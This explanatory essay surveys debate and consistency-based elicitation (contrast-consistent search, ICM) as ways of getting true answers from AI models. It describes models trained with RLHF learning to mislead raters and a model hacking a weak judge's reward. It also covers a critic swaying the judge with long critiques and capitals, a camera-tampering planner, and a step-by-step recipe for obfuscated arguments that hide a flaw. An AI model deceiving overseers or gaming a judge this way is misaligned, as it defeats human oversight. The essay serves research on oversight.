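# Obfuscated Arguments and Coherent False Beliefs: Two Ways of Failing to Get the Truth from AI Models

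## What are debate and consistency-based elicitation for?

Debate and consistency-based elicitation are two families of methods for getting true answers from AI models on questions that people cannot check. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which did better. Consistency-based elicitation uses an algorithm, rather than arguments and a judge, to search for a set of answers that fit together, since true answers always do.

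Debate and consistency-based elicitation both respond to a weakness in the usual way of training AI models. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and reward it for answers approved by people, or by a second model standing in for them. This rewards correct answers only when the rater can recognize them; otherwise it rewards answers that look right. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) attributed this problem to the training objective. A model that learns to imitate human writing may reproduce common misconceptions, and a model that learns to please raters may produce errors the raters cannot see. Burns and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem, because it does not come from a lack of ability.

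*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard form of training on approval. Human raters typically had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, a question-answering test, and by 18.3% on APPS, a programming test.

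When the rater is a model, the same drift can appear within a single training run. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, rewarding its solutions according to the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising while true accuracy peaked early and then fell, so without the correct answers nobody could have known when to stop training.

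Most work that people want from AI models can't be checked against an answer key. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent makes many small choices, including several that are defensible and some that nobody thought to forbid, such as computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the finished paper as a whole.

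However, the model may have the relevant facts. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner that chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model has information about the tampering that the people watching the footage lack.

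In 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* turned this into a target. If a model can efficiently find the correct answer to a problem, the method of supervision should favor that answer and need only a manageable number of human judgments. Barnes explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that people who can learn everything a model knows can ask it whether it is deceiving them, or whether its plan has consequences they would object to. The target doesn't cover plain incompetence, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it has no idea what cliffs are, since there is no hidden knowledge to extract.

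### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a game between two models. Each model sees a question and states an answer, then the two take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The judge's verdict sets the debaters' reward. The judge can be a person, or a model standing in for that person, since training takes far more debates than people have time to read. After training, users need only the opening answer, so the debate can be skipped. The scheme depends on what Irving and colleagues call an empirical claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

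Their example is a choice of holiday, Alaska or Bali, for a traveler without a valid passport. It also shows the recursive form of debate, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other chooses which part to dispute. Suppose the traveler leaves in five weeks, and there are two debaters, Alice, who argues for Bali, and Bob, who argues for Alaska.

1. Alice splits the claim "Bali is the better choice" into subclaims that would together establish it: Bali will be warmer, the flight fits the budget, and a new passport will arrive in time.
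2. Bob picks the subclaim that looks false, the one about the passport.
3. Alice splits that in turn: the traveler can apply this week, and the expedited service takes two weeks.
4. Bob attacks the two-week figure.
5. The judge looks up the processing time and rules on that figure alone. If it is right, Alice wins the debate, and if it is wrong, Bob does.

Alice's case is an argument tree, in which a claim is broken into subclaims, and those are broken down in turn until each is simple enough to judge. The processing time is a leaf claim, meaning it sits at the bottom of the tree and the judge is supposed to check it directly. The judge can also draw a conclusion about the weather and the price of the flight, even though nobody examined them, because Bob wanted to win and would have challenged whichever part of Alice's case was false. A single path through the tree is therefore evidence about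 the whole tree if a capable opponent chose the path. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can watch two professionals play the game out and count the score.

If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is nine levels deep, it has a billion leaf claims, but a debate reaches one of them in nine steps. This is why people originally hoped that debate would let a judge settle questions whose full argument is far too long for anyone to read.

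Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob says which half, Alice divides that half's count in the same way, and they repeat this until, after about n rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests whether that number is prime. For n = 1,000, the debate takes about a thousand rounds, even though no computer could ever list every number in the range.

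The general result comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Working alone, H can answer the problems in the class called P. If a model hands H a solution to check, the reach extends to NP. With two debaters, Alice can win on a question q exactly when

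∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has a further statement, and so on, until H accepts. Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE. That class holds every problem an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Barnes and Christiano later added a rule that lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, and with it they extended the result to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE.

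These are theorems about optimal play, and their proofs assume that the debaters have unlimited computation. In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know the true counts to say which half Alice miscounted. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for this takes on the order of 2^(n/2) steps, which makes Bob's task impossible at n = 1,000, although the judge's is still trivial.

Irving and colleagues offered the theorem only as an analogy, and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano had hoped for an intermediate result, in which a trained model might represent a huge argument compactly inside itself and unpack only the disputed part for the judge. By 2020 they thought this was too optimistic. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should start from what models can learn, though it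 calls it "tempting" to read the theorem as a promise about human judges.

Debate can still help. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics training, with the same weak judge, accuracy stopped collapsing after its peak. The peak rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. But they had to cap the critic's visible critiques at 150 words, because in early runs without a cap the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not it was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post that shares the paper's title, add that even the capped critic used bold type and capital letters to try to sway the judge. The gain was modest, and it came on problems where a short critique can often point to the mistake.

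### Searching for answers that fit together

Consistency-based elicitation starts from the observation that truths cannot contradict one another. Suppose that nobody could weigh metals, and that a model had read a great deal about them. Take four yes-or-no questions:

- Is gold denser than lead?
- Is lead denser than gold?
- Is lead denser than iron?
- Is gold denser than iron?

A labeling assigns true or false to every claim in a set, here the four claims that answering "yes" to each question would assert. There are sixteen possible labelings. Ignoring ties, the first two questions must have opposite answers, which leaves eight. If gold is denser than lead and lead is denser than iron, then gold must be denser than iron, and the same holds with every comparison reversed. This rules out two more. The remaining six correspond to the six possible orders of three metals, and one of them is the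 true labeling (yes, no, yes, yes).

Logic alone can't choose among the six orders, so the algorithm relies on the model, on the assumption that a model which has learned from so much text will represent the true order more strongly than the other five. Burns and colleagues introduced this idea for language models with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which searches a model's internal activations for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which also looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from the others.

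Such a method has no judge, so there is nobody to flatter or mislead. It also needs no opponent and no labels (answers that people have supplied in advance). People still choose the questions and the conditions that the answers must meet, but they don't need to know any of the answers, and the algorithm handles a question beyond human ability in the same way as an easy one.

Early results gave the idea some support. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions before the real one to see whether a model would keep answering wrongly. One model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy when they took answers from its outputs. CCS, which uses the model's activations instead, scored 82.1% before and 83.8% after. Wen and colleagues tried a task on which models far outperform people, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Their human annotators scored 60%, while ICM reached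 80%, as good as training on the correct labels. Both tests used questions with known answers, because accuracy can't be measured without them, and the hope is that the methods will also work on questions whose answers aren't known.

### Two ways of knowing

There are two families of methods because Barnes and Christiano worked from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation. The other is learning from data and generalizing, as when a physicist who has solved hundreds of problems senses that a certain approach will get messy.

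Debate can bring out what a model knows if the judge can follow every step of an argument for it. It does badly with rules of thumb supported only by their success on past examples. Barnes pointed out on AXRP that a debater can cite such a rule, but the judge could check it only by going back through the training data, and could hardly do that every time one came up. Debate may therefore miss much of what a model knows. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write down, in reasonable time, an argument that would justify a layperson in the same confidence.

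Consistency-based elicitation relies on knowledge the model learned from patterns in data, and it doesn't ask the model for its reasons. Wen and colleagues say that a pretrained model already has concepts such as truthfulness and mathematical correctness, and that the task is to draw them out.

The division is rough, since a debater may well rely on instinct to choose which subclaim to attack, and the metals example used a little logic. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) goes further and analyzes debate and ICM within one theory, as ways of making a model's behaviors jointly more likely. Still, the division predicts fairly well where each method has problems.

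Debate fails when a dishonest debater produces an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters know the argument has a flaw, but neither can find it. Consistency-based elicitation fails when the search returns a coherent false labeling, which satisfies every consistency condition imposed but gets many of the claims wrong.

Both failures have appeared in experiments. Barnes and Christiano found obfuscated arguments in debates between people about physics problems. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of elicitation methods on data in which another property, such as political leaning, was more salient to the model than truth, and found that none worked reliably.

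Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward for debate. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate flaws, or they could find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from data without arguing each case. The second way runs into the problem that elicitation has not solved. Elicitation has to rule out labelings that are coherent but false, and two obvious things to try are having an opponent look for errors and having a person check a few answers. This raises the question of whether either failure can be fixed without the remedy for the other.

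## How can a debater win with a flaw that neither side can find?

A team at OpenAI came across obfuscated arguments in debates between people, which it began running in 2019. Two people who understood a question well stood in for future models, and someone who didn't understand it acted as judge. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a wrong answer by any means available. If the dishonest debaters could find a reliable way to win, models trained to win probably would too.

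The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs next to nothing. In *Writeup*, an early account of the project, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small improvement over guessing would not have shown.

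Workers recruited online to judge debates often paid little attention or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano gave candidates a short test. They accepted people who got all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected careful readers who would still find the debates difficult. But the team had found earlier, in 2019, that even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably pick the right answer in the first debates, which had no fixed format.

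### The earlier tricks and the rules that stopped them

The simplest trick was evasion. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debates recursive, with fixed rounds. In each round, both sides make a few short claims and object to the other's, and the next round deals with only one of those objections.

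Narrow rounds made it easier to exploit ambiguity. A debater had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define an unfamiliar concept precisely. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but their displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the part under attack, and a judge looking only at that part could easily miss the switch.

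The remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the rules require saving a copy of that debater, which the opponent can question later. The copy has no record of how the debate continued, so it can't tailor its answers to what came afterward. Suppose Alice is now the dishonest debater and Bob the honest one. Bob asks a copy of Alice whether "displacement" refers to the ice alone or to the ice and the air together.

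- If the copy answers "the ice alone", Bob attacks the step from greater displacement to spilling water.
- If it answers "the ice and the air", Bob attacks the claim that the whole iceberg sinks lower, since the air doesn't sink but escapes.
- If it gives different answers when Bob repeats the question, Bob shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so human debaters had to approximate the rule. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could restart from the original statement. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement could answer.

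The extension from PSPACE to NEXP also relies on this rule. The intermediate states of a very long computation may be too large for the judge to read, and any short description of such a state is ambiguous. Bob can ask copies of Alice for single bits, which commits Alice to one exact version of the whole computation, and then challenge the incorrect step.

Barnes and Christiano added rules against several smaller tricks. A dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but misleading in combination, so the rules let the opponent shift the dispute to which answer those claims really favored. A debater could also exaggerate their confidence. Someone who gives 99.99% for a claim that is really 98% likely will look better than an honest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a scoring rule under which debaters score highest on average by giving honest probabilities.

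A dishonest debater could also keep dragging the debate back to the same point, so debaters now lost a small part of their score each time they chose where to go next. As Barnes explained on AXRP, an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lose points several times and recover them all on reaching it. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points because there is no mistake to reach.

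This works only if the honest debater knows where the flaw is. Cross-examination has the same limitation, because it shows Bob what Alice means but not which of her claims is false. Even with all these rules, Alice could still win by giving an argument whose flaw Bob couldn't locate.

### Too long to search

Barnes met an early case while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the Bernoulli argument was wrong but couldn't find the flaw. Under the rules Barnes and colleagues were using, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

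By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that a dishonest debater could often create this situation on purpose. In an obfuscated argument, only a few steps are flawed, and the argument is too large for anyone to find them by a simple search. Bob can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

This would do little harm if honest arguments looked different. However, an honest argument can also be very long, and can also depend on so many steps that a few errors would ruin it. Alice can then attack it in the same words that Bob used, by insisting that there must be an error somewhere. The judge has to tell these two cases apart:

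| | Obfuscated argument for a false answer | Honest argument for a true answer |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The answer is false | The answer is true |
| The defender's position | An error is too unlikely to matter | An error is too unlikely to matter |
| The critic's position | There is probably an error somewhere | There is probably an error somewhere |
| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is almost always correct | It is always correct |

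Obfuscation also requires that Bob can't convince the judge that Alice would be able to find an error in his argument if it had one. If he could, her failure to produce an error would be good evidence for him. Bob may be unable to establish that claim because it is false, because he doesn't know whether it is true, or because he knows it only from having seen many examples, which is hard to convey in a debate.

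### How to build one

Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for a debater who has to defend an answer, whether or not it is true:

1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure that the subclaim has enough content to support the answer, and that an honest debater might plausibly make it.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
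4. Repeat the procedure many times.

Alice ends up either defending something true or having many unrefuted false claims that she can easily use to argue for a false answer.

The 50% figure gives Bob the worst possible odds. When the answer is wrong, either the subclaim or the step from it to the answer must be wrong, and Bob has to choose which to attack. If the subclaim were 90% likely to be false, Bob would attack it, and he would choose correctly ten times in a row in about 35% of debates. At 50%, he would do so in about one debate in a thousand.

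In formal logic, the recipe becomes exact. The expression A ⇒ F means "A implies F", and it is false only when A is true and F is false. Suppose that Alice has to defend a false claim F. Alice picks a proposition A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these prove F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, then (1) is false and (2) is true, because an implication with a false premise counts as true. If A is true, then (1) is true and (2) is false.

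Alice then splits both claims, using new propositions B and C that are also 50% likely to be true:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair again proves the claim above it, so the judge can find no fault with the reasoning. There is still exactly one false claim, and each of the four is equally likely to be the false one:

| If A is | and | the false claim is |
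|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | (1.1) |
| false | B is false | (1.2) |
| true | C is true | (2.1) |
| true | C is false | (2.2) |

This continues at every depth because Alice can split any claim G in the tree into P ⇒ G and (P ⇒ G) ⇒ G, where P is a new proposition.

- If G is true, both parts are true, because an implication with a true conclusion is always true.
- If G is false and P is true, the first part is false. The second part is true, because its premise is false.
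- If G is false and P is false, the first part is true. The second part is false, because it goes from a true premise to a false conclusion.

So a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim splits into one true and one false. Since the first split produced exactly one false claim, every later level has exactly one as well. (Read as a labeling, the tree marks every claim true, and is consistent even though it makes one mistake at each level.)

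At depth 10 there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaf claims, one of which is false. If the judge checks 50 of them at random, the chance of finding it is 50/1,024, or about 5%. To have a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 973. A debate that follows a single path, with Bob guessing at each of the ten branches, reaches the false leaf about 0.1% of the time. Alice has to produce only ten propositions for that path.

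The construction spreads an error thinly, but it isn't a realistic argument, because its claims grow longer toward the bottom of the tree and a judge needs them to get simpler. Barnes and colleagues had described a case that avoids this problem and is similar to the prime-counting debate of Irving and colleagues. In it, both debaters can count the items in a small block exactly but can only estimate the count for most larger ranges.

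Suppose they know the true total for a range of 1,024 blocks, and Alice overstates it by eight. She divides the excess evenly between the two halves, then divides it again at each later split. Bob's estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong, so he guesses each time. When the debate reaches single blocks, around eight of the 1,024 counts are wrong, and Bob arrives at one of them less than 1% of the time. The judge can easily check a single block's count here, but will usually find that Alice's is correct.

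Barnes and Christiano thought they could do the same for every physics question they were studying. They wrote out dishonest trees for the iceberg problem, a problem about a circular train track and one about a ball on a string. The early branches didn't show which half held the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it without looking through every claim.

The honest trees they wrote for comparison were also hard to judge. Less than half of the argument already took around 30 claims to write out. The two sides' probabilities for a leaf claim differed by at most about four percentage points (100% against 96%), so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side, which is probably too much to ask of a judge. In one honest tree about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one claim, and would have had to go back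 and rebuild that part of the argument.

### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. The debate is about whether the number has any factors besides 1 and itself. Bob argues correctly that it does. Bob runs a primality test, which can show that a number has factors without finding them, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Alice picks some number X and argues:

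- (1) RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
- (2) RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one of these is false. Barnes and Christiano point out that if Bob could reliably tell which, Bob could factor RSA-2048.

The example needs a small fix, because Bob can always name a false claim. One prime factor of RSA-2048 is below its square root and the other is above it, so (2) is false if X is below the square root and (1) is false if X is above it. Alice can avoid this by discussing only possible factors up to the square root, since a number with no prime factors in that range is prime. That range contains only one of the two factors, so Bob has to guess which side of X it is on.

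If Alice keeps halving the range, the debate reaches a single number after about a thousand steps. The judge then divides RSA-2048 by that number. Unless Bob has guessed right almost every time, the judge finds a remainder and rules for Alice. Alice can likewise object that a step in Bob's proof is wrong without knowing which one.

RSA-2048 still has no publicly known factors. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that tracks factoring attempts, it was unbroken on December 1, 2026, and would be roughly 35 billion times harder to factor than the largest number publicly factored. That number has 896 bits, and Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, reports factoring it in September with the AI model Claude. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI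 Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to succeed in a real debate, because it looks different from Bob's. The proof behind a primality test is fairly short, and finding a mistake in it would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If Bob explains this, the judge can treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as evidence that there is none, while Bob's failure to find the factors doesn't show that they don't exist. People could also ban arguments like Alice's. The physics trees were more worrying because Barnes and Christiano could find no comparable difference there.

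### What debaters with limited computation can establish

The PSPACE theorem assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano argue that without this assumption, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own computing resources. If the debaters run in polynomial time, debate reaches only the complexity class MA.

MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and gives Arthur a single proof. Arthur checks it in polynomial time using random numbers, with a small chance of error. The class is close to NP, in which the checker uses no randomness and makes no errors. In both classes, the proof must be short enough to write out and check, a limit that debate was meant to overcome.

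A reader of the post suggested that both debaters write their arguments in full, in language the judge understands, and then quote the passages in the other's text that they think are wrong. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and is close to how they would run debates in practice, but it can't solve problems outside the complexity class MA. If there is enough computation to check every step, a debate may be unnecessary, because both sides can write out their proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker can check them.

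*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, shows how much work a hidden flaw can add to a debate. Suppose a model solves a problem in a thousand steps, each of which would take another thousand to spell out for a person, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would write down the thousand steps, Bob would point to the wrong one, and Alice would spell out only that one, for a total of two thousand. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, Bob may have to check all of them in detail, which brings the total back to a million.

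An argument's length matters less if its conclusion can still hold when a few of its claims are false. Suppose a conclusion is false only when at least a tenth of the leaf claims are false. If the conclusion is false, 50 random checks will then find a false leaf claim more than 99% of the time, however large the tree is. Prover-estimator debate, a later protocol, relies on a related kind of robustness. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument small enough or robust enough to check at random.

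### Do obfuscated arguments look suspicious?

Barnes and Christiano considered two possible signs that an argument was designed to hide a flaw, but honest arguments can show both. The first is that the argument doesn't match the reasoning by which the debater really reached the answer. An honest debater's argument may not match either, because people solve problems with shortcuts and instincts, which they have to justify to the judge or do without in a debate. The second sign is that the argument is long and depends on every one of its steps. This is also true of many honest arguments, such as mathematical proofs, and people have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

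As a further remedy, one commenter proposed that when the honest debater recognizes an obfuscated argument, the two sides could debate whether it is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough. An expert who suspects obfuscation may be relying only on an instinct gained from experience, and the suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it to the judge.

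How suspicious an argument looks also depends on what the judge knows. Barnes said on AXRP that a long argument about mechanics might seem fishy to someone who knows that arguments from energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Debate is most useful on subjects the judge doesn't understand, where the judge is also least likely to notice anything odd.

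A stronger reason for doubt is that obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct outside a few special cases. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* pointed out that a dishonest debater must spread the chance of error over many leaf claims. This is easy with prime factors, but on other subjects a lie may soon lead to contradictions. The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. When the task is to find the best of something, for example, Alice can offer the best answer so far while knowing that more work would turn up a better one. Bob can usually expose this with some extra computation. Factoring is different because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is so wide.

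The experiments can't show how common the harder cases are. Barnes acknowledged on AXRP that the team had not robustly shown that debaters can use the strategy at will. The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a person could get good at the strategy with practice. In reply to a commenter, Barnes and Christiano said they had not systematically tested the arguments on other experts. They would have welcomed such experiments, but warned that models might be able to use the strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

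## Why does consistency not single out the truth?

The weakness of consistency-based elicitation is easier to establish than how often a dishonest debater could hide a flaw, which is still partly a matter of judgment. A few lines of algebra show that a labeling can satisfy every condition of the best-known consistency method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), and still be wrong about any of the questions.

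### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for yes-or-no questions. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text). There are five steps:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
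2. Run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).
3. Normalize the activations. The texts in a pair differ in two ways: one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Subtracting the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", removes the first difference and should leave the second.
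4. Pass each normalized activation φ̃(x) through the probe, p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b). Here θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The output is meant to be the probability that the text is true.
5. Adjust θ and b to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, on average over all the pairs.

The loss is the sum of two terms. The consistency term is small when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to 1:

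L_consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

The confidence term is small when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

L_confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Neither term is enough alone, as a few examples show:

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

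Without the confidence term, a probe could answer 0.5 to everything. Without the consistency term, it could call every text false.

To answer a question after training, CCS averages the two estimates of "yes", ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)], and checks whether the result is above 0.5. Burns and colleagues reported an average accuracy of 71.2% over ten datasets and five models. The models' own answers, corrected for any bias toward one answer, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels scored 83.7%.

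### Which group is the true one?

A trained probe sorts the answers into two groups, but the loss doesn't determine which group is true. A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Someone has to specify whether a high output means "true" or "false".

Burns and colleagues got this bit from the correct answers, by scoring each probe both ways and reporting the higher accuracy. Wen and colleagues did the same when they used CCS as a baseline for ICM. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still includes CCS, for which it uses the training labels only to choose the direction.

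Burns and colleagues also described a way to find the bit without labels. If two statements fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false, and the group it falls into is the false one. The method requires a model that can evaluate combined claims. It also assumes that the groups consist of true and false statements. If they did, the missing bit would hardly matter, because a single trusted label could supply it.

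### Every labeling ties

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss cannot guarantee this. For any way of assigning "yes" or "no" to the questions, some probe gives exactly those answers and has a loss of zero (Theorem 1).

Three questions are enough to see why. Compare the true labels with the labels from an arbitrary rule, "answer yes if the question begins with *Is*":

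| Labeling | Question | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Are cats mammals? | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| True | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
| True | Is grass green? | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Arbitrary | Are cats mammals? | 0 | 1 | [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 | min{0, 1}² = 0 |
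| Arbitrary | Is 22 + 59 = 237? | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |
| Arbitrary | Is grass green? | 1 | 0 | [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 | min{1, 0}² = 0 |

The arbitrary rule has zero loss even though it gives wrong answers about cats and arithmetic. Reversing all its answers wouldn't make it correct, because its answer about grass would then be wrong.

The general proof uses the same calculation. Let h(q) be the label of question q, either 0 or 1, and set p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The consistency term is then [h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q)))]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h(q), 1 − h(q)}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.

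Three questions have 2³ = 8 labelings, and all eight tie. With N questions, all 2^N labelings tie. For a thousand questions, 2^N has 302 digits, and more than 99% of the labelings agree with the truth on only 45% to 55% of the questions.

CCS allows so many labelings because it compares each answer only with its own opposite. In the earlier example about the densities of metals, logic reduced sixteen labelings to six. CCS would leave all sixteen tied, including those that mark both "gold is denser than lead" and "lead is denser than gold" as true. Burns and colleagues listed further consistency conditions as a possible improvement.

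The first theorem concerns probes that output exactly 0 or 1, which a real probe can only approach. The second theorem removes this restriction. Given any probe and any labeling, we can replace each of the probe's two outputs p with 1 − p wherever its answer differs from the labeling. The new probe's answers match the labeling, and its loss is the same as the old probe's.

For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 for both pairs, because each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1, so it needs a small change. Farquhar and colleagues used min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which is also 0.01 for both pairs.

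The second theorem therefore covers the imperfect probes that training produces in practice. A probe for any other labeling could have reached the same loss as the trained probe, whatever that loss is, so a low loss is no evidence that the labels are true.

### What breaks the tie?

Farquhar and colleagues note that both theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that training would find them or even that a probe of the simple form CCS uses could express them. When there are many more questions than numbers in an activation, a probe of that form can produce only some of the 2^N labelings. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues add that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect these simple probes to find knowledge, since nobody has shown that they should find it rather than many other things.

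If the loss doesn't favor one labeling over another, the labeling that CCS finds depends on the training procedure, the wording of the prompt and what the model represents. In practice, CCS tends to find a salient feature, meaning a property of the inputs that the model represents strongly.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. A probe measures activations along one direction. Let X and Y be the measurements for the two texts in a pair. Normalization makes both average out to zero, so the variance of their difference is

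Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY),

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two parts are large when the measurements are far from zero, which lets the probe be confident. The last part adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which is what consistency requires. A direction along which the two texts differ strongly will therefore tend to have a low loss, whatever the difference is about.

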